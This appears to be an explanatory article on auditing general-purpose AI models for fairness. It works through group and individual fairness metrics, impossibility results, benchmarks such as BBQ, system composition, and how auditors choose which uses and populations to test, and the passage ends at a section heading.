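# Fairness auditing of general-purpose AI across many populations, tasks and attributes

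## What a fairness audit measures, and why general-purpose models make it harder

A fairness audit measures how an AI model treats different groups of people and compares the result with a stated standard. Auditors define the groups by sensitive attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race, age, religion or disability on which unequal treatment may be wrongful. An auditor might run past job applications through a screening model and compare the share of men and the share of women it recommends for interview. Any difference between groups in a measured outcome is a disparity. Whether a disparity is unfair depends on the standard, and researchers have proposed many standards, some of which contradict each other.

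Most of these standards come from work on models with a single job, such as scoring loan applicants or estimating whether a defendant will be arrested again. People can use a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, including ones its maker did not foresee. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that fairness researchers disagree about a great deal but broadly agree that fairness depends on context, and that a general-purpose model has no fixed context. They also distinguish providers, which make a model available to others, from deployers, which put it to a particular use. Meta is a provider of Llama, and the payments company Klarna was a deployer when it built an assistant on OpenAI's models.

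### Two kinds of harm

People suffer allocative harm when they unfairly lose access to a job, loan, home or other opportunity because of the group they belong to. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays groups. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces both terms to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Its examples of representational harm come from search engines, which returned more images of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Such results harm a group's standing by shaping what people believe about it, even though no one loses a job at the moment of the search.

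In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define representational harm in terms of text that further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. In their account, stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else, even when the generalisation is flattering. Demeaning text disempowers a group by setting it apart, for instance as deviant. Erasure disregards real differences, as in the claim that bisexuality does not exist.

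A model may also work worse for some people than for others. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines capability fairness as performance that is equal across groups, or different for a justifiable reason. The paper recommends measuring it because researchers rarely benchmark the real-world allocations that follow from generated text, and performance gaps are easier to test. Such gaps can lead to allocative harm. Speech recognisers make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, as Raman and colleagues recount, and if a court uses one for its transcripts, those errors can enter the official record and affect a judgment.

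Research has covered these harms unevenly. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) listed papers proposing techniques for language systems, placing four under allocative harm and dozens under stereotyping. Five years later, Raman and colleagues found that much of the work on generative AI still concentrated on representational harm. An employer who wants to know whether a model keeps anyone from getting an interview therefore has less research to draw on than one who wants to know whether it repeats stereotypes.

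### Comparing groups

Suppose a model recommends applicants for interview, 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the employer knows which of them can do the job. (Real employers find this out only about the people they hire, so even this toy case assumes more than most auditors have.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants able to do the job | 50 | 20 |
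| Able applicants the model recommends | 40 | 16 |
| Unable applicants the model recommends | 10 | 16 |
| All applicants the model recommends | 50 | 32 |

Write $Y=1$ for an applicant who can do the job, $\hat{Y}=1$ for one the model recommends, and $A$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires the same rate of recommendation in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2)$$

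The model fails this test because the two groups' rates are 50% and 32%. A looser version, modelled on the "80% rule" in legal writing, requires the lower rate to be more than 0.8 of the higher one. The model fails that too, with a ratio of 0.64.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares like with like. Among people who can do the job the rates must match, and likewise among people who cannot:

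$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The same model meets this standard because it recommends 80% of the able applicants in each group (40 of 50 and 16 of 20) and 20% of the unable ones (10 of 50 and 16 of 80). Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires equal recommendation rates only among able applicants.

Calibration applies to models that output a score $R$, read as a probability. Of the people who score 0.7, about 70% should turn out to have the property in question, and this should hold inside every group $a$:

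$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r$$

A model that gives only a yes or a no has no score to calibrate, so the usual substitute is equal precision, which means that a recommendation should be right equally often in each group. In the table, recommendations are right 80% of the time for group 1 (40 of 50) and 50% for group 2 (16 of 32). A recruiter who learned this would have a reason to discount the model's recommendations for group 2, including those for able applicants.

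No adjustment of the model can easily repair this. If a fraction $p$ of a group can do the job, and the model recommends a fraction $t$ of the able and $f$ of the unable, its precision for that group is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Equalized odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in every group, so if $p$ differs between groups, precision must differ too, unless the model never recommends an unable applicant (or never recommends an able one). *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a corresponding result for scores that are calibrated within each group. Such scores can have the same average for able applicants in every group, and the same average for unable applicants in every group, only if the groups have the same base rate $p$ or prediction is perfect. These conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates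 are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

Critics of COMPAS, a tool that assigns risk scores to criminal defendants in the United States, found that it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk and white defendants as lower-risk. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. These findings could both be true because the two groups had different rates of rearrest.

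So an auditor has to choose a criterion. Hardt and colleagues argue against demographic parity because an employer could satisfy it by choosing able applicants from one group and unable ones from the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is hired. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever base rates differ. Equalized odds is unreliable when the record of $Y$ is biased, because it treats that record as correct. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records overstate crime there, and a model can satisfy equalized odds against those records while reproducing their bias. The same problem arises in hiring if ability to do the job is measured by a prejudiced manager's ratings.

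### Comparing individuals

Group rates can match while particular people fare badly, and this was the complaint that led Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, to propose individual fairness: similar people should get similar treatment. If $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which a model gives person $x$ each possible outcome, then for every two people

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

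where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities and $d$ is how different the two people are for the task at hand. Everything depends on $d$. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) builds one for hiring partly out of job experience, dividing the gap between two applicants by the largest gap in the data. Somebody has to defend such a choice. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and want it public and open to dispute.

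Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. Formally, take a person with attribute $a$ and other features $x$, and write $\hat{Y}_{b}$ for the decision the model would give that person if the attribute were $b$. Then for every value $b$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{b}=1 \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a}=1 \mid x, a)$$

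The subscript means setting the attribute to a value and letting the consequences follow, while background facts about the person that the model's user cannot observe stay the same. Their illustration is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Pricing by colour overcharges that group even though the insurer never looks at race. An auditor can detect this only by changing the car's colour along with the driver's race, because race influences the choice of colour. Summaries often omit this point; for example, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates the idea with a loan applicant whose other attributes all stay constant.

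A matched-pair test gives the model two inputs that differ only in an attribute cue, which is anything that tells the model about an attribute, such as an explicit statement, a name, a dialect or an accent. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated minority home-seekers. Labour economists adapted it to hiring as correspondence testing. IZA's *Correspondence testing studies* explains that researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. In the best-known case, described in the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, Bertrand and Mullainathan put either White-sounding or Black-sounding names on otherwise identical résumés. The White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, an advantage equal to about eight more years of experience.

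An auditor can run thousands of matched-pair tests on a language model in an afternoon, which is the main reason they are so common. But the chapter describes them as tests of blindness, meaning whether a decision-maker directly uses the attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan kept the applicants' neighbourhoods the same within each pair, so their figure probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics affect real applicants. Critics have also asked whether employers reacted to race or to something else a name can suggest, such as social class or unfamiliarity.

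### What a credit score has and a language model lacks

An auditor can do a lot when the setting is fixed. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, each linked to the person's race, recorded as one of four values, and to whether the person failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. From these three variables, they computed the effects of each fairness standard. With one cut-off for everybody, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted qualified far less often than comparable white or Asian borrowers. A lender using that single cut-off would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

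Even so, they described this as "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". They constructed two imaginary lenders, one whose score uses a stand-in for ethnicity and one whose score uses only income. The statistics for score, group and repayment are exactly the same for both lenders, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell them apart.

A language model's users decide its task, and there may be no $Y$ at all, since no later event reveals which of two email drafts was the correct one. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that audits of recidivism models usually concern one jurisdiction with its particular mix of people, whereas the text used to train a language model is not a database of people and has no identifiable target population. Sensitive attributes also mostly go unrecorded, and without them neither the group metrics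 nor the usual measures of counterfactual fairness apply directly. Yet the model may infer these attributes anyway, so deleting the "sex" field from a form achieves little when the rest of the text reveals it. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and other models could guess an author's age, location or gender from Reddit profiles.

An employer might use a general-purpose model to summarise résumés for a recruiter, while a hospital uses the same model to draft replies to patients' messages and a school uses it to tutor pupils in mathematics.

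The résumé summaries are the closest to credit scoring. The concern is allocative harm, the employer can record who gets an interview, and swapping a man's name for a woman's should not change the substance of the summary. The recruiter still decides, so a slanted summary causes harm only if it changes that decision. At the hospital, the same swap can rightly change the answer. Sex and pregnancy matter to many diagnoses, and a model that ignored them would be worse, so an auditor there would do better to compare how often the drafts miss an emergency in each group. The tutor doesn't select anyone, so an auditor might instead check whether pupils who write in a dialect get explanations as good as their classmates', and whether the word problems always cast boys as the engineers, which is a matter of representation. The same model can pass in one of these settings and fail in another, and no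 single number would describe its fairness in all of them.

### Counting the cells

The number of things to test grows by multiplication. Suppose an auditor records sex in three values, race in five, age in four bands, disability in two and religion in six. A person can then have any of

$$3 \times 5 \times 4 \times 2 \times 6 = 720$$

profiles. Now let people put the model to 50 uses in 10 languages, and treat the speakers of each language as one population. Each combination of a use, a population and a set of attribute values is a cell that an auditor could test on its own, and there are $720 \times 50 \times 10 = 360{,}000$ of them. By the same reckoning, the credit-score study had four.

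Testing each attribute separately requires far fewer cells. The five attributes have only 20 values between them, which makes 10,000 cells instead of 360,000. But such an audit could find no problem in the treatment of women or of older people and still miss one that affects older women, an intersectional group. Adding a sixth attribute with four values would raise the larger figure to 1.44 million, and every cell needs many answers before a rate means anything. Some cells are practically empty, such as those for school pupils over 65, and many others hardly matter. Anthis and colleagues give this growth in the number of cells as one reason why no general-purpose model can be fair in every context. An auditor with a limited budget has to leave nearly all the cells untested and needs grounds for choosing which ones to test.

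### The early benchmarks

The first widely used tests of language models avoided the problem by fixing the questions in advance. The best known is *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for QA (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which has 325 handwritten templates that expand into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one item, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the model must answer who was forgetful. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is some form of "unknown". A longer version adds that the younger person could not remember people's names, to test whether the model follows a stereotype over stated evidence.

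When the text did not contain the answer, the models of that time often picked a person anyway, and up to 77% of their errors matched the stereotype. When the text contained the answer, accuracy was up to 3.4 percentage points lower if that answer went against the stereotype.

BBQ has nine categories that each cover one attribute, plus two that cross race with gender and race with socio-economic status. The crossed categories have only 50 of the 325 templates, but those templates produce 27,120 questions, nearly half the total, according to the category counts in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024). Results on the crossed questions were inconsistent, and Parrish and colleagues could not conclude that the models responded to combinations of attributes. Other benchmarks of the period, including StereoSet, WinoBias and BOLD, covered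 only single attributes.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) still reports BBQ results for gender, nationality and religion separately, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues found in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) that most existing benchmarks audit one attribute at a time. When they added more attributes to existing test items, near-perfect average scores on some tasks hid individual answers that changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

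Parrish and colleagues warned against reading too much into a good result on BBQ. It covers stereotypes current in the English-speaking United States, with 25 templates for most categories. They wrote that it was unlikely to give a valid measure of bias for a model used on very different text, which would surely include a hospital's patient messages.

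## What an audit of a general-purpose model can promise

Before choosing tests, an auditor has to decide what claim the audit should support. A provider would like to announce that its model is fair. An employer may need only the much narrower claim that the model recommends men and women at similar rates for the jobs the employer advertises. Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can support the provider's claim. They rely on several earlier proofs, some of which have stranger assumptions than a summary suggests.

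### The argument against a fair language model

The simplest claim to fairness, that a model never receives the sensitive attribute, is hard to make for a model that reads free text. Goldman Sachs defended the Apple Card with this claim after married couples noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands. A lender can delete a column from a table, but Anthis and colleagues point out that free text has no column to delete. They imagine a sentence in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence meaningless, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. In Spanish or German, where nouns have grammatical gender, removing gender might require a new vocabulary.

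They then argue that different uses and populations need different standards. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar people are, and nobody has one that works for both lending and medical advice. Counterfactual fairness depends on identifying causes and effects correctly, which is hard even for a single task.

Removing an attribute from inside the model to fix a problem in one use can damage another use. A lender may want a model that ignores gender, while someone drafting an email about a gender dispute at work may need one that takes gender into account. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in any use would leave too little information for most tasks. Partial removal has also worked poorly. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) placed "computer programmer" near "he" and "homemaker" near "she", and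 they proposed erasing the gender direction. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that such methods mostly hid the bias, because the affected words stayed close to one another.

Finally, two models can each meet a fairness standard while a system that combines them does not. Anthis and colleagues mention the February 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which varied the race and sex of people in images of historical settings where nearly everyone had been a European man. Outsiders struggled to work out how a text request had led to the image.

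Two of these steps concern making a model fair by deleting attributes from text or from the model itself. They show that a provider can't promise fairness by pointing to how it built the model. They matter less to an auditor, who measures outputs, or to a deployer, who can strip names from résumés before the model receives them. The steps about populations and joined systems matter directly to audits because they limit what a good test result implies about anything else. Anthis and colleagues concede that they did not develop the argument mathematically, and they leave open how far a real system could partly satisfy the standards. The papers they build on fill some of these gaps.

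### One model in two towns

Suppose a model approves 80% of people who have some feature, say a relevant qualification, and 20% of people who lack it, whatever their group. In one town half of each group has the qualification. In another, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have it. The approval rates in the second town are

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

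| | First town, either group | Second town, group 1 | Second town, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the qualification | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| People the model approves | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Approved people who have the qualification | 80% | 90% | 63% |

An auditor in the first town would find no gap in approval rates. In the second town the gap is 24 points, and the lower rate is 0.61 of the higher one, so the model also fails the 80% rule. If qualification is the outcome that matters, the same model satisfies equalized odds in both towns, because it approves 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in every group in both towns. So whether the first town's result holds in the second depends on which fairness standard the auditor picked.

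For this model the gap is 0.6 times the difference between the groups' shares of qualified people, so it can't exceed 60 points. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that there is no such limit for a model that gives each person a definite yes or no. They were testing a hope, shared by many researchers, that a regulator could process a dataset once into a "representation" from which nobody could build an unfair model, and then distribute that representation for any use.

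Their proof starts with any rule that does not give everybody the same answer and any division of people into two groups. One group must contain people the rule approves, and the other must contain people it rejects. In a population made up only of those people, half from each group, the rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. So the only rules that are safe in every population are the useless ones that give everybody the same answer.

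In the same paper, Lechner and colleagues also considered a fixed population with a changing task. Suppose a representation lets its users predict perfectly who can do a job and who will repay a loan. A user could then hire people based on the loan prediction, or lend based on the job prediction. The paper showed that if the two predictions differ, these misuses can both satisfy equalized odds only if the groups have equal rates of ability and equal rates of repayment.

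These strong conclusions depend on strong assumptions. They assume yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and a possibly malicious user who can build any rule the representation allows. The result about two tasks also requires perfect accuracy on both. Most importantly, the proof about populations allows any population at all, including one that consists only of approved members of one group and rejected members of the other, which no employer will ever have as an applicant pool. Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve demographic parity, and they leave for later work how much a representation could guarantee when tasks are similar.

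It is reasonable to assume a malicious user when a provider lets anyone use its model, but not when an employer audits its own hiring. In both cases, the theorem rules out a promise about every possible population, but it sets no minimum on the gap in populations like the one the auditor tested.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, supply much of what is missing. They assume that the new population differs from the tested one by no more than a stated amount, and they calculate the worst gap that could follow. In the simplest case only the share of qualified people changes. Let $B_g$ be the most that share can move in group $g$, and let $t_g$ and $f_g$ be the fractions of qualified and unqualified people in that group whom the model approves. For two groups,

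$$\text{new gap} \le \text{tested gap} + B_1\,|t_1 - f_1| + B_2\,|t_2 - f_2|$$

Each group's share moved by 20 points between the two towns, so the limit is $0 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, which equals the gap that appeared. If each share had moved by at most five points, the gap could not have exceeded six points. The formula also implies a trade-off, because the better a model separates qualified from unqualified people, the more its approval gap depends on who applies.

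Chen and colleagues tested their limits on about 1.6 million records from an American census survey, using simple models that predicted whether men and women earned more than $50,000 a year. When they applied a model trained on 2014 data to the same state in 2018, the limit overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. They also applied a model to a different state, using a version of the formula for changes in people's other characteristics. There, the limit on the approval gap was useful for only some of the cut-offs they tried.

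So approximate fairness can persist when the population changes if someone can predict how large the change will be. The formula above also holds only if $t_g$ and $f_g$ stay constant. That is a strong assumption for a language model that starts receiving résumés in another language, since it may recognise fewer of the qualifications they list.

### Joining systems together

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) begins with an example in which an employer with a job to fill and a seller of household goods compete for an advertising slot. Both want to reach the same two people, who are equally suited to the job. Suppose the employer bids for each person half the time, which is fair. The seller bids 80% of the time for the first person and 20% for the second, because the first is more likely to buy, and it outbids the employer whenever it bids. The first person then sees the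 job advertisement with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$ and the second with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, even though neither advertiser did anything unfair by the standard of its own task.

They proved that, apart from trivial cases, any two tasks have classifiers that are fair alone but unfair when they compete like this, whatever rule settles ties. The proof does not establish that most combinations fail, and the paper also describes some that work. For example, a platform could choose an advertiser at random before either bids, and let only that advertiser decide. This keeps both tasks fair, but fewer advertisements are shown.

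Group standards can mislead in both directions here. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of admission at any college, while in the other group half have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in, so both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two colleges, the chance of at least one offer is 93.75% in the uniform group and averages 87.5% in the mixed one. An auditor would now report a disparity, although no difference between individuals has grown, and Dwork and Ilvento treat the violation as a technicality. In their more worrying opposite case, an employer notices that sellers of household goods are outbidding it for women, and it raises its bids until men and women see the job ad equally often. The sellers still outbid the employer for mothers, so the extra ads go to women without children, and a comparison by sex finds no disparity even though mothers are still missing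 the ad.

In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) studied how often fair components combine into an unfair system in recommender systems, which often multiply several scores to rank items. They first constructed an example with four books, where one score predicts clicks and the other predicts ratings. Each score alone places the two non-white authors first and last, with the white authors between them, but multiplying the scores puts both white authors on top. On real data, including data from a large commercial recommender, they found that making the components fairer removed most of the whole system's unfairness, but they had to improve every component, not just one.

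That is good evidence that the worst case is not the usual one, at least where a system multiplies numbers. A chain of language models is harder to reason about, because one model passes text to the next and a small slant in a summary could matter a great deal or not at all. An auditor should therefore test the whole chain. If one model summarises résumés and another ranks the summaries, that means feeding in résumés and comparing the rankings. A provider's tests of the summariser can't replace this test, but nothing in these proofs prevents an employer from running it.

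### How much the standards really conflict

Anthis and colleagues treat it as established that standards such as equal error rates and calibration can't be met at the same time in the real world, "even to an approximation". That claim is stronger than what has been proved.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS scores for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, according to the records. Her formula is the earlier one for precision, solved for the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label (FPR). Here $p$ is the share who reoffend, PPV is the label's precision, and FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses:

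$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

With those base rates, a tool that has 65% precision and misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups must wrongly label 34% of Black non-reoffenders and 21% of white ones as likely to reoffend. No redesign can remove that 13-point gap while precision and the share of reoffenders missed stay equal across the two groups.

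Now allow a difference of five points on each measure. Let precision be 67.5% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants, and let the tool miss 42.5% and 37.5% of reoffenders. The false positive rates come out at 28.8% and 24.0%. All three gaps are now five points or less, even though the base rates are still 12 points apart. (This shows only that the arithmetic allows it. Building a tool that accurate is a separate problem.)

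Kleinberg and colleagues' result for approximate fairness is compatible with this, because it does not establish how quickly the gap in base rates or the prediction errors must shrink as the tolerance shrinks. At a tolerance of five points, both may still be large.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, listed combinations of precision and error rates on a fine grid and counted those that satisfied all three standards across every pair of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations remained as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

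They also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three standards without lowering precision. Two of the 16 outcome-attribute pairs listed in the main text had no solution at any selection size. In one of these, from a Ukrainian exam, the outcome occurred for about 4% of female and 11% of male pupils, so a small gap in base rates doesn't guarantee a solution when the outcome is rare. A larger limitation is that the search used the true outcomes, and a model that has to predict them may never find the selections that the search found. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, come closer to practice with a method that adjusts a model's outputs to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision as nearly as possible. They report improvements across these standards with little loss of performance.

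Intersectional groups make this harder. Bell and colleagues showed that dividing groups further, for instance by both race and sex, can increase the largest difference in base rates but never reduce it. An auditor who sets a five-point tolerance for men and women may find that no tool could meet it for every combination of sex, race and age.

Meeting even a single fairness standard can make a model less accurate. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) considers a group whose cases are harder, so that even the best rule makes some errors on them. Suppose no model could draft a correct reply to more than 80% of older patients' messages, because their symptoms are more ambiguous, while 95% is possible for everyone else. Equal error rates would then require at least 20% errors for everybody, which the hospital could reach only by giving younger patients worse answers. A looser standard allows a lower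 error rate. If the hospital accepts an error rate for younger patients that is half the rate for older ones, Than's formula puts the minimum overall error rate at 10%. An auditor who finds unequal errors therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether the hospital could have done better.

None of these theorems applies to uses such as drafting email, where there is no outcome to check against.

### Letting the model pick the standard

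Anthis and colleagues suggest a way around their own argument. Language models follow instructions and pick up patterns that their designers miss, so a model might eventually follow a general instruction to apply whatever fairness standard suits the context. They cite Ganguli and colleagues (2023), who got impressive results on bias benchmarks just by telling models to avoid harmful outputs. Anthis and colleagues also warn that a model enforcing fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

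The idea is plausible for standards that apply to a single answer. A model could recognise that it is screening job applicants and disregard their sex, then recognise a medical question and take sex into account. The idea is less plausible for group standards. Equalising approval rates in the second town requires knowing that 70% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified. A model that handles one application at a time does not have those figures, however much it has learned about hiring. Lechner and colleagues identified the same obstacle for designers of representations. The employer could supply the figures or submit all the applications together, but would then be doing much of the work needed to meet the standard.

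The context also doesn't always determine which standard is right. The model in the second town satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, and people who agree on every fact about the town can disagree about whether that is fair. An instruction to be fair in context might well reduce disparities, but an auditor still has to test it as part of the system.

### Claims that an audit can support

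An auditor can set an upper bound on the disparity in named cells. For example, an auditor could report that the overall gap between men and women is at most three percentage points, calculated from the rates at which the whole system recommends qualified and unqualified applicants of each sex for interview. That finding would cover only English-language applications for one employer's warehouse jobs, using one version of the model and one set of instructions. Changing any of these details could change the result.

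Chen and colleagues argue that a guarantee of fairness should come with a limit on how far it holds when the population changes. Suppose the system recommends 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants, and the employer expects the shares of men and women who are qualified to each move by up to five points over the year. The three-point limit then becomes $3 + 0.6 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 5 = 9$ points. An employer that can accept only five points would need a tighter test or a steadier pool of applicants.

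An auditor can also report a failure, and one cell is enough to establish it. The 24-point gap in the second town refutes any claim that the model approves the two groups at equal rates wherever people use it, however many other towns show no gap. The auditor still has to name the fairness standard, because the same figures satisfy equalized odds. A single failure also does not show how common such failures are, particularly if the auditor tested where they seemed likely.

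No audit can support a certificate for the whole model. Such a certificate would have to cover untested cells and uses nobody has thought of yet, in populations of any make-up. An average over the tested cells would not justify one either, because it can hide a large gap in a single cell. A model with no gap in 99 cells and a 24-point gap in the hundredth has an average gap of about a quarter of a point. A provider can instead publish the cells it has tested, with the limit it found for each, so that a hospital or a school can see whether its use is among them.

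## Choosing which uses and populations to test

Choosing which cells to test starts with a list of uses. An auditor has to assemble that list from records of what people ask the model to do, laws that apply specifically to certain decisions, reports of past failures, and conversations with the people the model affects.

### Where the list comes from

The largest public records of use come from the providers. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and used language models to classify one message from each, so that no person read them. Nearly 80% of the messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% concerned programming. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the record to September 2026. One of its downloads divides messages among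 the work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's survey of what jobs involve. Auditors can use it as a list of activities weighted by their share of messages.

The employer, hospital and school from the earlier example would barely appear in either dataset, because both cover only accounts that individuals manage. Chatterji and colleagues also left out users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, people who had opted out of model training, and deleted conversations. A recruiter who pasted 40 résumés into a personal account could be included, but she would count as one user, and the 40 applicants would appear only as text in her message.

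In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) gives separate figures for its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. These figures capture more business use, but only from traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. The report also shows that a short sample can mislead. Earlier editions used seven days of data at a time, while this one sampled continuously. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An auditor who sampled only one week in May would have greatly underestimated how often people asked about tax in April.

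The tasks seem to change more slowly than their shares of traffic. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported more than 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. In its next report, Anthropic (2026) found that the top ten's share had fallen to 19% by February, though almost all the tasks had appeared in an earlier sample. An auditor who tested only February's top ten would have missed about four-fifths of the traffic.

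Legislators have already identified some serious decisions, such as filtering job applications and scoring credit, which the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. But Raman and colleagues point out that the Act's criteria emphasise health and safety more than bias, so an auditor who copies its list gets uses that legislators chose largely for other reasons. A list of regulated decisions would also usually omit the word problems a tutor sets and uses that appeared after the law passed. A provider's ban is a poor reason to exclude a use, since some deployers may ignore the ban.

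Incident reports identify only uses where somebody has noticed a problem. Married couples could compare their Apple Card limits, but a single applicant could not, and a woman whose chatbot suggests nursing cannot see what it would have suggested to a man. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that biases linked to users' names could reinforce stereotypes across millions of people without any one of them detecting it.

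Affected people can name harms that don't appear in logs or laws. Eloundou and colleagues describe a survey in which Muslim participants expected their names to be among the main reasons a language model might treat them unfairly, which an auditor can test. But people can't detect a two-point gap in interview rates from their own experience, and auditors hear only from the people they reach. Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, warn that the communities a bias affects most are often the most excluded from designing the tests. They also mention people who never chose to use a system, such as residents of a town that adopts a predictive policing tool.

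### Picking from the list

Suppose a model receives a million requests a month across five uses, and the auditor can examine only 1,000 answers. The harm weight below is how bad one unfair answer in each use would be compared with one slanted email.

| Use | Requests a month | Harm weight | Answers examined, by volume | Answers examined, by volume × weight | Answers examined, in equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
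| Drafting emails | 600,000 | 1 | 600 | 49 | 200 |
| Answering factual questions | 300,000 | 1 | 300 | 24 | 200 |
| Tutoring in mathematics | 99,000 | 5 | 99 | 40 | 200 |
| Summarising job applications | 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 73 | 200 |
| Drafting replies to patients | 100 | 100,000 | 0 | 813 | 200 |

Allocating tests by volume would give the hospital none. A random draw of 1,000 requests would instead have a 90% chance of including no patient messages and a 41% chance of including no job applications. Volume is still the right basis for estimating how often an ordinary request gets a slanted answer, and small slants in email could add up over 600,000 drafts.

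Weighting uses by their stakes reverses the order, but the result depends on weights chosen by intuition. If a missed emergency has a weight of 1,000 instead of 100,000, the hospital's allocation drops from 813 answers to 42, and most of the difference goes to emails and job applications. This method also depends on someone having recognised that a use is serious.

Dividing tests equally among the categories of a task classification covers uses that nobody ranked highly, but the result depends on the categories. O*NET describes paid jobs, while Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. In a category as broad as "advice", harmless questions about gardening can hide a problem with career advice. Equal division also gives trivial uses as much testing as serious ones.

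Survey statisticians combine these methods by selecting some items for certain and drawing others at random. From 3,000 tasks, an auditor could select the 20 with the worst consequences and then draw 80 at random from the remaining 2,980. If one in 20 of the remaining tasks had a serious disparity, the draw would include at least one of them 98% of the time. If only three of the 2,980 did, the chance would be about 8%. Only the random draw supports an estimate for tasks the auditor never tested. The other 20 are selected by hand because an 8% chance of noticing a disparity in them would be unacceptable.

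### Seventy decisions and 66 everyday tasks

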